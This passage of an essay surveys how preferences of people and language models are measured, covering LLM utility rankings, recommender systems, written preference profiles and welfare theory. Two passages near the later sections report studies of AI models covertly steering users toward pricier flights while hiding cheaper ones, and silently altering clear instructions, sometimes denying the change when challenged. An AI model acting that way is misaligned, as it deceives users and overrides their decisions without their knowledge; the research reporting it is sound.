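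A single ranking can also produce violations in the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, so a violation alone doesn't prove that there are several rankings. Suppose B is always worth 1 and C is always worth 0, while A averages 2 with a standard deviation of 3. Then A beats B 63% of the time and B always beats C, but A beats C only 75% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings* therefore compares the observed violations with those expected from a single ranking plus noise, and finds that the observed ones follow a pattern. In choices about moral dilemmas by the model gpt-oss-20b, whole blocks of items departed from the overall order. Models remained inconsistent even when the researchers held the instructions and the order of the options fixed.

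Fitting one ranking to such answers repeats the mistake of fitting one Bradley–Terry model to two groups of people who disagree. The ranking may still predict most answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The lowest accuracy for any model on any subject was 88.9%. Both papers can be right, since a single ranking can predict 94% of choices even if the other 6% follow a different pattern.

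### Letting models abstain

Forced choices can hide a model's indifference, just as they can hide an annotator's. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They first asked the models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and called the results stated preferences. They then gave the models 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which the values conflicted, and called those choices revealed preferences. Both are written answers, so a "revealed" preference here is what a model says it would do in an imaginary case.

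In the abstract comparisons, models gave one of the two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The models' answers varied more on the dilemmas, where Llama models mostly still chose a side and some Mistral models almost never did.

The researchers ranked each model's values from its decisive answers, then measured how well its stated and revealed rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

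| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither test | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the abstract comparisons only | Higher in general, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tests | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons removed the weakest preferences, and the rest matched the forced choices better. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models gave too few decisive answers to produce a reliable ranking, so the low agreement in that case doesn't show that the models contradicted themselves.

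Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better agreement between the two rankings when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). There was no clear relationship with the other two formats. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, agreement didn't reliably improve, and the Claude models became less consistent.

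Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, so "depends" can be a sensible answer, and someone who gives it may still have firm preferences about particular cases. This reasoning is harder to apply to the models that kept giving neutral answers in detailed dilemmas, although even a detailed dilemma can leave out facts that matter.

### What would count as a stable preference

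Mazeika and colleagues look for one set of values that predicts a model's choices across many outcomes, including gambles and answers in its own words. They expect a model's answers to vary with wording and order, as people's do, and use probabilities to allow for this. An occasional reversal matters little by their standard if the average choices form a consistent ranking.

Their critics set conditions on how a model's choices vary. *Multiple latent orderings* argues that the remaining inconsistencies should look like random error around one ranking. Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest giving more weight to choices that a model still makes when it could abstain. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model should be equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same option. If A and B both stand for a kayak, a model that picks A 80% of the time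 is responding to the label.

People would fail some of these tests. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences when asked to price bets instead of choosing between them, but few would conclude that they wanted nothing. Testing one preference at a time is more useful than asking whether a model has preferences in general. A model might choose less poverty over an asteroid strike however the options were ordered or worded, even when it could abstain, but have no stable preference between a kayak and a horse. The critics' evidence gives strong reason to doubt that such a model prefers either the kayak or the horse, but almost none to doubt that it prefers less poverty.

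Even if a model always gives the same answer, that doesn't show it will act to bring about the outcome it chose. The model gives up nothing by choosing a kayak in a questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and, as its title indicates, found a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. We would have the same doubt about a person who always said she preferred kayaks but never tried to get one.

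## Asking people what they want in words

Joan could also tell the video service what she wants. If she types "fewer violent films on weeknights", she has named a feature of films, said when it matters and asked for a change from what the service does now. She could add a reason ("they keep me awake"), an exception ("unless my brother is staying") or a goal ("I'd like to get into opera this year"). The goal concerns things she hasn't watched and may not enjoy yet, so her viewing record doesn't show it.

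### How many ratings one sentence replaces

To learn the same thing from stars, the service would have to sort Joan's ratings into four groups, for violent and calm films on weeknights and at weekends. It would then check whether violence lowers her ratings more on weeknights:

d = (calm − violent on weeknights) − (calm − violent at weekends)

Each term is the average rating in one group. Suppose the true value of d is one star, and ratings within a group have a standard deviation of one star because some films are better than others. With n ratings in each group, d has a standard error of 2/√n. With 16 ratings per group, or 64 in all, the standard error is 0.5 stars. The true difference is then two standard errors from zero, but the usual statistical test would still miss it about half the time. If d is only half a star, the service needs 256 ratings in all for the same chance of detecting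 it.

Joan would also have to watch 16 violent films on weeknights to show that she wants fewer of them. The service might need fewer if other viewers' records followed the same pattern, but the ratings would still be ambiguous. The violent films may have been longer, for example. Weeknights may matter because she works the next day, or because her flatmate is at home. She may also enjoy violent films just as much on a Tuesday and give them five stars, but sleep badly afterwards. In that case d is zero, and no number of ratings would convey her request.

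Her sentence is ambiguous too. It doesn't specify how many is "fewer", whether *Alien* counts as violent or whether Friday is a weeknight. But the service can ask, and she can settle each point with a short answer.

### Predictions from written profiles

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three ways of representing people's preferences: the usual table of users and items, a free-text profile of each person, and a short list of readable features that a language model produced from each profile. Joan's list might include "violence on weeknights: low".

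Predictions from text were much better than collaborative filtering when the system had little history for a person, and they remained competitive as histories grew. A new member can write a paragraph about her tastes before she has rated anything. The short list of features kept most of the text's predictive value, and Joan could check it more easily than a vector. Simple combinations of all three representations predicted best.

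Combining sources helps when they make different errors, as in the Netflix Prize. *GenZ* (2025) gives a reason to expect that text and viewing records do. It describes a program that searched for film features that could predict the vectors collaborative filtering had fitted to Netflix data. When GPT-5 proposed features without seeing the data, it chose genre, plot, themes and pacing. The search instead found particular actors and composers, specific awards, franchises and periods such as 1995 to 2000. The vectors predicted from these features scored about 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.5 for GPT-5's features. Joan would probably describe her taste by genre and mood too, and may never have noticed that she watches a lot of films from the late 1990s.

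People can also edit a written profile. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), a language model writes a person's profile by summarising the content of the items in their history. A program is then trained to turn that text into a vector that matches the one an existing recommender gives the same person, so the recommender can score items from the text. If Joan deletes a line about crime dramas, her scores can change. However, the original vector gives more accurate recommendations than the text for people with a known history.

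Text can also supply the strength of preference that a rank list leaves out. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) had people describe their tastes in roles they might be assigned. A language model then converted the descriptions into cardinal utilities, numbers that some allocation methods need and that people find tedious to provide. But the model must infer strength of feeling from wording, so someone who writes that she would "love" every role causes the same problem as Sam, who gives five stars freely.

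### Tastes that are hard to describe

People can't always explain what they like. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) asked 23 employees of a technology company to pick their favourites from 12 articles and 12 images and give their reasons. The most common reasons, with a frequency of 83%, were about the person's own interests, habits or plans. Felt reactions, such as "this is beautiful", are typically harder to put into words. Their frequency was 77% for images and 32% for articles, so a written profile may work better for news than for photographs.

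Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a shared preference words can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them, including upvotes on stories, decisions to accept research papers and choices of which news to put on a homepage. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they trained three kinds of model:

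| What the model uses | Example for a research paper |
|---|---|
| Checks that a program can run | The experiments are reproducible |
| Those checks, plus written criteria that a language model applies | The paper compares its method with suitable alternatives |
| The text itself, with people's judgements as training examples | The presentation is elegant |

The gap between the last two models estimates what the criteria leave out. For stories on a Reddit forum, the model with written criteria scored a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, and the model trained on the text did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the criteria captured

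(66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) = 57%

of the preference that the best model could predict.

Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review, though individual tasks varied. The share tended to be smaller when more people took part in the judgement. For expert lists of the best stories, criteria captured all of the predictable preference.

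A longer list of criteria would probably not close the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score for the Reddit stories from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the researchers estimated that adding more would raise it to at most 66.8%. When human annotators read texts that only the full model rated highly, they noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, but often struggled to describe these qualities in more detail. Spangher and colleagues also cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

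What the written criteria omit affects choices. When the two models picked different papers as likely to be cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also had both models rank answers to the same prompts, most of them written by AI. The full model's favourite came around the 70th percentile in the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's favourite came only around the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. Choosing by written criteria therefore seems to lose some of the quality that the criteria omit. No people judged these answers, though, so both models could be wrong.

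All of this concerns standards that a group shares. The analysis treats personal taste as noise, so it doesn't measure how much of her own taste Joan could describe. She may do worse than the criteria did, because programs found the criteria by searching through thousands of labelled examples.

### Correcting what a program has inferred

If Joan chooses *Alien* over *Titanic*, a program can't tell whether she wanted suspense, a shorter film or no romance. But she may be able to correct a description of her taste, even if she couldn't have written it herself. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a way to show people what a program has inferred about their taste and let them change it.

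For many pairs of films, a language model lists reasons for choosing each film, then groups the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity. The program finds the direction in its numerical representation of films that best matches each dimension. After a person chooses between films, the program shows the three dimensions on which those films differ most, with a guess at the person's attitude to each. Some participants could only keep or remove each guess, while others could move it along a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

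The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in how often the program correctly predicted a choice it hadn't trained on.

| Change to the program | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Named dimensions, plus keeping or removing guesses | +4.5 more | −0.7 |
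| Named dimensions, plus choosing among five levels | +2.3 more | +2.6 more |

The dimensions alone, without any corrections, produced the largest gain. A language model had narrowed the possible reasons to plausible ones, so the program did not have to consider thousands of irrelevant differences. Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more.

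Having participants keep or remove guesses about films didn't improve predictions at all, yet they clearly preferred the profiles that used their answers. They may have recognised their own answers in those profiles. A profile may also describe someone's lasting taste well but fail to predict which film she would "rather watch right now", which was the question in the experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the program for the accuracy test after participants had judged the profiles. Still, a person's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it will predict her choices.

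### Preferences formed in conversation

Sometimes people haven't yet formed the preferences they are asked to describe. A beginner who wants hiking boots can state her size and budget, but if she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, she can't say how much of it she wants. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shopping assistants wrongly treat such customers as experts who can state their preferences when asked.

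Their model, CoPref, keeps a list of the features on which a user has formed a preference. The list starts short and grows during the conversation. It uses a distinction from economics:

- Search features, such as price, need only a question.
- Experience features, such as a neckline, need examples, because the user knows what she likes when she sees it.
- Credence features, such as the difference between two fabrics, need an explanation.

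The researchers checked these ideas with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after examples and 75% after an explanation. Participants differed in which features they needed help with. The study didn't test whether the new preferences lasted or led to better purchases.

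Saracay and colleagues then built a test in which AI assistants talked to simulated customers for up to five turns and recommended five items. Each customer's target was a product a real person had bought, or a film or book a real person had rated highly. The assistant succeeded only if the customer picked the target from the five, based on the preferences the customer had formed by that point.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had a full list of preferences from the start, but the model and customer together succeeded only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when customers could answer every question and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. It had the best result in any category, 56% on clothes, but scored only 21% on films, where the older, smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 46%. GPT-5.2 often ended the conversation early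 and focused on searching, and none of the five models tended to offer explanations. Newer models have since replaced these.

Replacing the assistants' descriptions with ones that listed every catalogue feature raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%. Such descriptions are less practical for real customers than for simulated ones, since the films in the test had about 88 relevant features each. CoPref also assumes that one example or explanation is enough, and that users never change their minds afterwards.

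### When helping becomes steering

CoPref's users form preferences in conversation, but the target item determines in advance what they will come to prefer. An assistant can fail to help them, but it can't talk them into wanting something else. A real beginner has no such target. Joan may come to want deep lugs if an assistant tells her that they grip well in mud and shows her three expensive pairs, or shallow lugs if it tells her that they are more comfortable on dry paths. Both statements are true, so an assistant can steer her without saying anything false.

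One test is whether she would have reached the same preference from a different, equally fair set of facts and examples. If not, the assistant's selection determined her preference. That may be harmless if she told the assistant where she walks and it chose facts relevant to that. It is more worrying if the shop earns more from deep lugs, or if she doesn't know that the assistant left anything out. This matters because conversational shopping assistants now serve hundreds of millions of customers, according to *Shopping Reasoning Bench* (2026).

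Steering is easier to detect when a person has already said what she wants. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested AI agents that had information suggesting whether a user was rich or poor. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost $336 on average for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. The wealthy users had asked for the lowest price, even though they may also value comfort. The models rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else, and usually offered the more expensive flight without revealing that a cheaper one existed. When users gave a maximum price in numbers, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

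### Controls in feeds and assistants

Feeds mostly offer controls that are simpler than writing a sentence. A viewer can press a thumbs-down on Netflix or mark a post as "not interested" on X, and some services ask new members to choose categories they like. Hulu's categories have included "Thrills & Chills" and "Edgy Animation".

Schnabel and colleagues, who studied preferences for articles and images, note that people mostly skip or ignore settings and introductory questionnaires. Their participants said they would make some effort to help a service learn their preferences faster, but their average rating was only 3.31 on a five-point scale. The researchers then designed a questionnaire around the kinds of reasons people had given, and it produced more accurate predictions than several standard methods for about the same effort or less. People may therefore use controls more if the questions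 resemble the way they already think about their choices. Another option is to interview people, as *Social Media Feed Elicitation* does. But participants in both studies had already agreed to answer questions, so neither study shows how many ordinary users would do so.

People tell a chatbot what they want mainly through their requests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to interpret those requests. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models should also use context such as earlier conversations, but should not reveal private information or let the context override the details of a request. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne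 vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should not mention the pregnancy.

The Spec also addresses steering. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it and help her reflect, but it shouldn't act as if she had already changed her mind. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The rule is sensible for Joan's midnight comedies too. A service could ask whether she still means to be asleep by eleven without switching the film off. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

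Chatbots don't always follow instructions. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business tasks, such as drafting agreed payment terms or a staff policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered an instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. Some of the changes may have improved the documents, but users can't reject changes they don't know about. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

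## Whether satisfying measured preferences serves people

A chatbot that quietly changes an instruction may produce a better document than the one the user asked for. Whether it has served her depends on whether people are better off when they get what they prefer or when they get what is good for them by some other standard. Designers of recommender systems mostly rely on preferences. Their usual justification has two premises and a conclusion:

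1. Signals such as clicks and ratings show what people prefer.
2. Satisfying people's preferences makes them better off.
3. Therefore, acting on the signals makes people better off.

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, connect this reasoning to welfare economics. Recommender research usually aims to find the best items for a user, meaning those most relevant to her, and they consider this close to the theory of revealed preference.

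Errors in the two premises combine. Suppose a service has to choose between two films for Joan. Its signals identify the one she prefers 90% of the time, and the one she prefers is better for her 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the service picks the better film with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The second product is the chance that the service misreads her preference but picks the better film anyway. Perfect signals would raise the total only to 0.8. Suppose that late at night the film she prefers is better for her only 40% of the time. Perfect signals would then lower the total from 0.42 to 0.40.

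### Missing foundations

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, so most of it lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They say researchers instead allude to older economic theories, which decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted.

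Recommenders may not have genuine information about the preferences that matter. One reason is that their predictions can influence the behavior later used to check them. If Joan watches a crime drama only because the service put it first, her record will seem to confirm the prediction that put it there.

Milano (2025) argues in *Automated recommendations* that the standard approach relies on untenable assumptions about what the data mean and implausible ones about what a recommendation should achieve. In *The Reward Puzzle in Recommender Systems*, Ojea Quintana and Milano (2025) also question whether a recommender estimates a stable pattern of preferences.

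Solving the inversion problem requires better data and a better theory of behaviour, and these could support the first premise. The second premise is a claim about welfare, which records of what Joan watches can't establish. Khosrowi and Beck propose an interdisciplinary research programme to give recommenders a coherent basis in welfare theory. Philosophers and economists have already done much of the work it would need.

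### Choosing against one's own interest

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished commitment from sympathy. A person acts from commitment if she chooses something she believes is worse for her than another available option, for instance because she thinks it is right. In sympathy, other people's welfare affects her own. If Joan watches her brother's amateur film because his pleasure makes her happy, she gains from it, but not if she watches out of duty and would have been happier reading. A video service would record the same viewing in both cases, and perhaps the same five-star rating.

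Likes are especially open to this problem because other people can often see them. Joan may like a friend's post about a fundraiser just to support him. If the feed then shows her more fundraisers, it is wrongly treating her loyalty to him as an interest in fundraisers.

In ordinary speech, Joan preferred to read but watched her brother's film out of duty. In Daniel Hausman's total sense of preference, which includes her sense of duty, she preferred to watch it. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that anyone who defines welfare as satisfying preferences should use the total sense. Under the ordinary sense, keeping a moral commitment that conflicted with a person's preferences would always make that person worse off. Hausman accepts that doing the right thing can be bad for someone, but not that keeping such a commitment always is.

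The usual justification has a false premise under either definition. In the ordinary sense of "preference", Joan's viewing doesn't show what she preferred, so the first premise fails. In the total sense it does, but she may have preferred the film entirely for her brother's sake. Satisfying her preference then needn't benefit her, so the second premise fails. A third option is to define a person's preferences as a ranking of options by how much they expect to benefit from each. Satisfying people's preferences would then benefit them whenever their expectations were correct. But preferences would be harder to infer from behaviour, because a click would have to show what Joan expected to be good for her.

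Hausman concludes that satisfying preferences does not constitute welfare, even if the preferences are rational and informed. Preferences can still be evidence of welfare, but Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, set two conditions. People must be concerned with their own interests and be reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Hausman and McPherson wanted to defend cost-benefit analysis, which measures welfare by what people are willing to pay, but the conditions apply to a recommender too.

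When Joan skips a song while cooking, she is probably trying to please herself, and she can probably judge the song well because she has just heard it. When she clicks on a video about a diet, she is thinking of her own interests but may be a poor judge of whether the diet will help. When she likes the fundraiser, she isn't thinking of her own interests. The same button or gesture can therefore be good evidence of welfare for one kind of item and poor evidence for another.

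Sarch (2015) objects that this defence is unfinished, because someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. A video service could begin to show this by asking people the next morning whether they were glad they had watched, though their answers would depend on what they had come to expect.

### Preferences adapted to poor options

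In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to discuss people who adjust their preferences to what they can get. If someone stops wanting something because she can't have it, satisfying her remaining preferences may not show that she is doing well.

Ratings can hide a decline in this way. Suppose viewers give a service three stars when it matches their expectations, and add or subtract a star for each point by which its quality differs from them:

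stars = 3 + quality − expectation

A viewer's ratings can rise because she expects less, even if what she is rating has not improved. Suppose she expects a film catalogue to have a quality of 3 and gives it four stars because its quality is 4. If the service drops its best films and the quality falls to 2, she gives two stars. If she later comes to expect only 1, she gives four stars again, although the quality is still 2. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises a similar problem for governments that judge policies by reported happiness, since institutions also shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives.

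Adaptation affects clicks too. A Welsh speaker who finds no films in Welsh may stop searching for them, and her record will then look like that of someone who never wanted any. If the service added Welsh films and she watched them, that would show her earlier lack of searches was poor evidence of her preferences.

Some preferences that began with a loss should still count. Someone who loses her hearing and comes to love painting, for example, gets real enjoyment from it. Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from those whose desires change without their noticing. A like doesn't record which happened, and people may disagree about whether the difference matters for welfare.

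### Preferences formed in answering

The first premise assumes that people have a preference before they give a signal. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct one when asked. The preference reversals that he and Sarah Lichtenstein found in gambling fit this view. Joan may have had no opinion of the glacier film until the service asked her to rate it, in which case her thumbs-up records a judgement that the question helped to create.

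A judgement that someone constructs in response to a question can still have value. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She may become frustrated with it only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking about the question, she realises that she wants to be a painter. She constructed this desire when asked, but if she keeps it after reflection, it may be a better guide to her life than her earlier preferences.

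Constructed preferences are less useful when the answer depends on how someone asks. If Joan would rate the glacier film above the comedy on a five-star scale but pick the comedy in a direct comparison, the service's choice of question determines which film she appears to prefer. The service could ask both ways and give less weight to answers that disagree, or ask for her reasons. If she liked the glacier film because she wants to understand the climate, that reason will remain useful even if her opinion of the film changes.

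### The case for relying on preferences

Defenders of satisfying preferences can accept that people choose badly and still argue that their preferences should be respected because the choice is theirs. On this view, Joan has a claim to decide how to spend her evening, and overriding her decision would wrong her even if she would be happier asleep.

Ignoring them also means that someone else, usually an official or an engineer, has to decide what is good for her. An engineer knows much less about Joan's life than she does, and works for a company that may gain from a convenient theory of her welfare. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) describes a position called pragmatic subjectivism, which treats this as a question of legitimacy. On this view, policymakers shouldn't impose an outside standard of wellbeing on people, and should proceed as if welfare depends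 on what people value, whether or not that theory is correct.

In an experiment reported in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) first elicited people's preferences and then had them choose with the help of personalised recommendations. When the algorithm served only the user's utility, people chose options with higher expected value. This shows that a recommender built around people's preferences can improve their choices, at least when there is a clear measure of what each option is worth to them.

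The most developed reply to the objections about mistakes is that only some preferences count. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) distinguishes three versions of the theory that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare.

| Version | Preferences that count | Joan at eleven, wanting another episode |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Those she has in the situation | Watching is better for her |
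| Informed | Those she can form with accurate information and careful judgement | It depends on what she would prefer after checking the episode's length and thinking about her interview |
| Ideal | Those she would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities | It depends on what she would prefer if she could work out every effect of staying up |

Fumagalli thinks the objections damage the actual and ideal versions but not the informed one. Actual preferences can rest on false beliefs or on how someone presents the options. Ideal preferences belong to a being so unlike Joan that they may reveal little about what is good for her. Informed preferences partly avoid both problems, because Joan could form them herself and they needn't be perfectly consistent.

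### Looking for the preference behind the choice

Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often divide the value that explains a choice into two parts:

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f)

U is the value that option x appears to have when a person chooses in context f, V is its value according to her true preferences, and b is the bias that the context adds. This formula can explain Joan's record with autoplay on and off in two ways. Autoplay may bias her towards watching, or having to press a button may bias her towards sleep.

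*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* calls such a model psychologically and philosophically problematic. The model's critics say it treats each person as having a rational agent inside her, with consistent preferences that her psychology distorts. They see no good reason to believe such an agent exists, so there may be no V to recover.

Fumagalli replies that the informed version doesn't need an inner agent. It requires a preference to be consistent and to rest on accurate information, whatever mental process produced it. He cites an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with the context, it is indeterminate which option is better for her, unless she has demonstrably misunderstood the options.

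This rule is cautious, but it gives no answer in the case that matters most here. Joan chooses to watch when autoplay is on and to sleep when it is off, and she fully understands both options. Beck, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, instead favours whichever preference fits better with the person's other attitudes. He also criticises recommender research, but he does not object to all use of preferences.

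*Endogenous preferences* illustrates this with Simon, who always chooses cake over fruit in the cafeteria at work. When he trains for a marathon, he regrets the cake and says he prefers fruit. The preference for fruit fits his regret and his ambition, so it is better evidence of his welfare. Likewise, a preference for sleep fits Joan's plan to be alert for her interview.

The method works only if the other attitudes stay fixed. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* points out that a large enough intervention can change those too. The article is about climate policy, but using a feed for hours a day over many years may have a comparable effect. The article proposes accepting that preferences identify only a range of acceptable options, and using other evidence about welfare to choose among them. A video service could treat both of Joan's choices as reasonable and use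 her reports of how she slept to decide whether to turn autoplay on.

### Desires about desires

Another way to select preferences is to ask people which of their desires they endorse. Joan wants another episode, but she also wishes that she didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of wish, a desire about one's own desires, a second-order desire. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behaviour, which reveals little about those desires. Brown also sees a benefit, since recommendations can prompt people to question who they are. Someone who keeps getting videos about painting might wonder whether she wants to paint. But if the service doesn't explain why it chose the videos, she may draw the wrong conclusion.

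*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* applies the idea to ratings. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, and she may give the film the same rating as someone who enjoys it without regret. The paper adds that having a guilty pleasure doesn't mean wanting to lose it, so a service would have to ask whether she wants her taste to change. One of the paper's authors, for example, says he would like to start enjoying mushrooms.

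This helps with induced preference shifts, where comparing Joan's old and new tastes couldn't show whether learning to love opera was good for her. If she had wanted to like opera, the change was welcome. The paper suggests that a service could ask for consent before making a recommendation likely to change someone's tastes, much as a film classification warns viewers in advance.

Second-order desires have their own weaknesses. The paper concedes that a recommender could first change which preferences people want to have, and then change their preferences with their apparent consent. People can also adopt second-order desires uncritically. If Joan feels guilty about comedies only because her parents looked down on them, her enjoyment may be a better guide to her welfare than her guilt.

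### Deciding which preferences count

If a theory counts only some preferences, someone has to decide which ones, and critics reply that this decision already involves a value judgement. Fumagalli quotes the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative". Less demanding standards raise the same difficulty. To say that Joan is informed enough to choose an episode, we have to decide whether she needs to know only its length or also how losing an hour's sleep affects people in interviews. Fumagalli accepts that the right amount of information varies with the person and the choice, and that not every set of conditions tracks welfare.

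Bernheim and Rangel's method needs a similar judgement. They set aside features of a situation that affect choices but are irrelevant to welfare. To treat autoplay as such a feature, an analyst has to decide that the effort of pressing a button doesn't matter to Joan. It might matter to someone who is exhausted or has painful hands.

More information wouldn't answer Sen's objection either, because a well-informed person can still accept a loss for someone else's sake. The theory could exclude such preferences, but then its defenders would have to decide which of Joan's concerns are about her own good, and her brother's happiness may well be one of them.

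Combining preferences raises the same issue for a whole population. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that designers who use voting methods or similar procedures still have to make important normative choices. A designer must decide, for instance, whether to count only what users want for themselves or also what they want for others. Milano and colleagues give the example of shoppers who choose cheap products without much thought for packaging or shipping distance. A recommender that follows these choices may produce environmental effects that the same shoppers, as a society, don't want.

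*Preferences versus opportunities* (2022) describes proposals to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. A video service would then be judged by what Joan can choose, including whether she can easily turn off autoplay or change how it ranks films. This avoids having to identify her true preferences. But designers would still have to decide which opportunities are worth providing, since a page with a thousand settings offers more choices than most people could use.

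Critics are right that judging welfare by preferences rests on a value judgement, but this isn't a reason to ignore preferences. Any other standard of welfare also rests on one, and a standard that gives no weight to a person's own view is harder to justify to that person. A service still can't claim to be neutral because it follows its data.

### Standards suited to a role

Developers who train AI models on people's judgements face the same question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, a group of four claims that researchers often hold together.

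| Claim | Main objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if maximising a utility function that represents their preferences | People make systematic errors and may have values that don't fit on one scale | Models of people with limited time and reasoning, and more than one score per option |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems on that basis | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable | Tool-like systems with only locally consistent preferences, or systems that reason about norms |
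| An AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences | Her preferences change and conflict across situations | Standards for the task, or the ideal of a good assistant |
| An AI system serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences | The combined result may not match welfare or what is morally acceptable | Standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on |

The central proposal is to align each system with standards suited to its social role. When Joan practises for her interview, a chatbot that follows her preferences might praise weak answers because she enjoys praise. A good interview coach would point out the weaknesses, even if Joan rated the session lower. An annotator who picks the answer she likes better combines her views on accuracy, tone and length. Developers could instead ask her which answer a good coach would give, so that she has to judge by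 a standard that isn't just her own taste.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how common the preferentist approach is. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%, and 91% didn't specify whose values the AI should follow.

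These figures probably overstate how common the approach is in the field as a whole. The researchers started from four influential papers, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from comparisons, and collected others that cited them. Papers that cite this work are likely to use preferences. The sample also ends in 2024. Some categories were hard to apply. The two annotators who read each paper agreed about 85% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53% of papers did so is weak.

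Smart and colleagues' more basic complaint is that researchers adopt a theory of value without stating it. Treating preferences as values implies, at a minimum, that values belong to individuals, stay the same over time and fit on a single scale. Smart and colleagues contrast this with a "thick" account, which describes what people value within the life of their society and appeared in only 3% of the papers.

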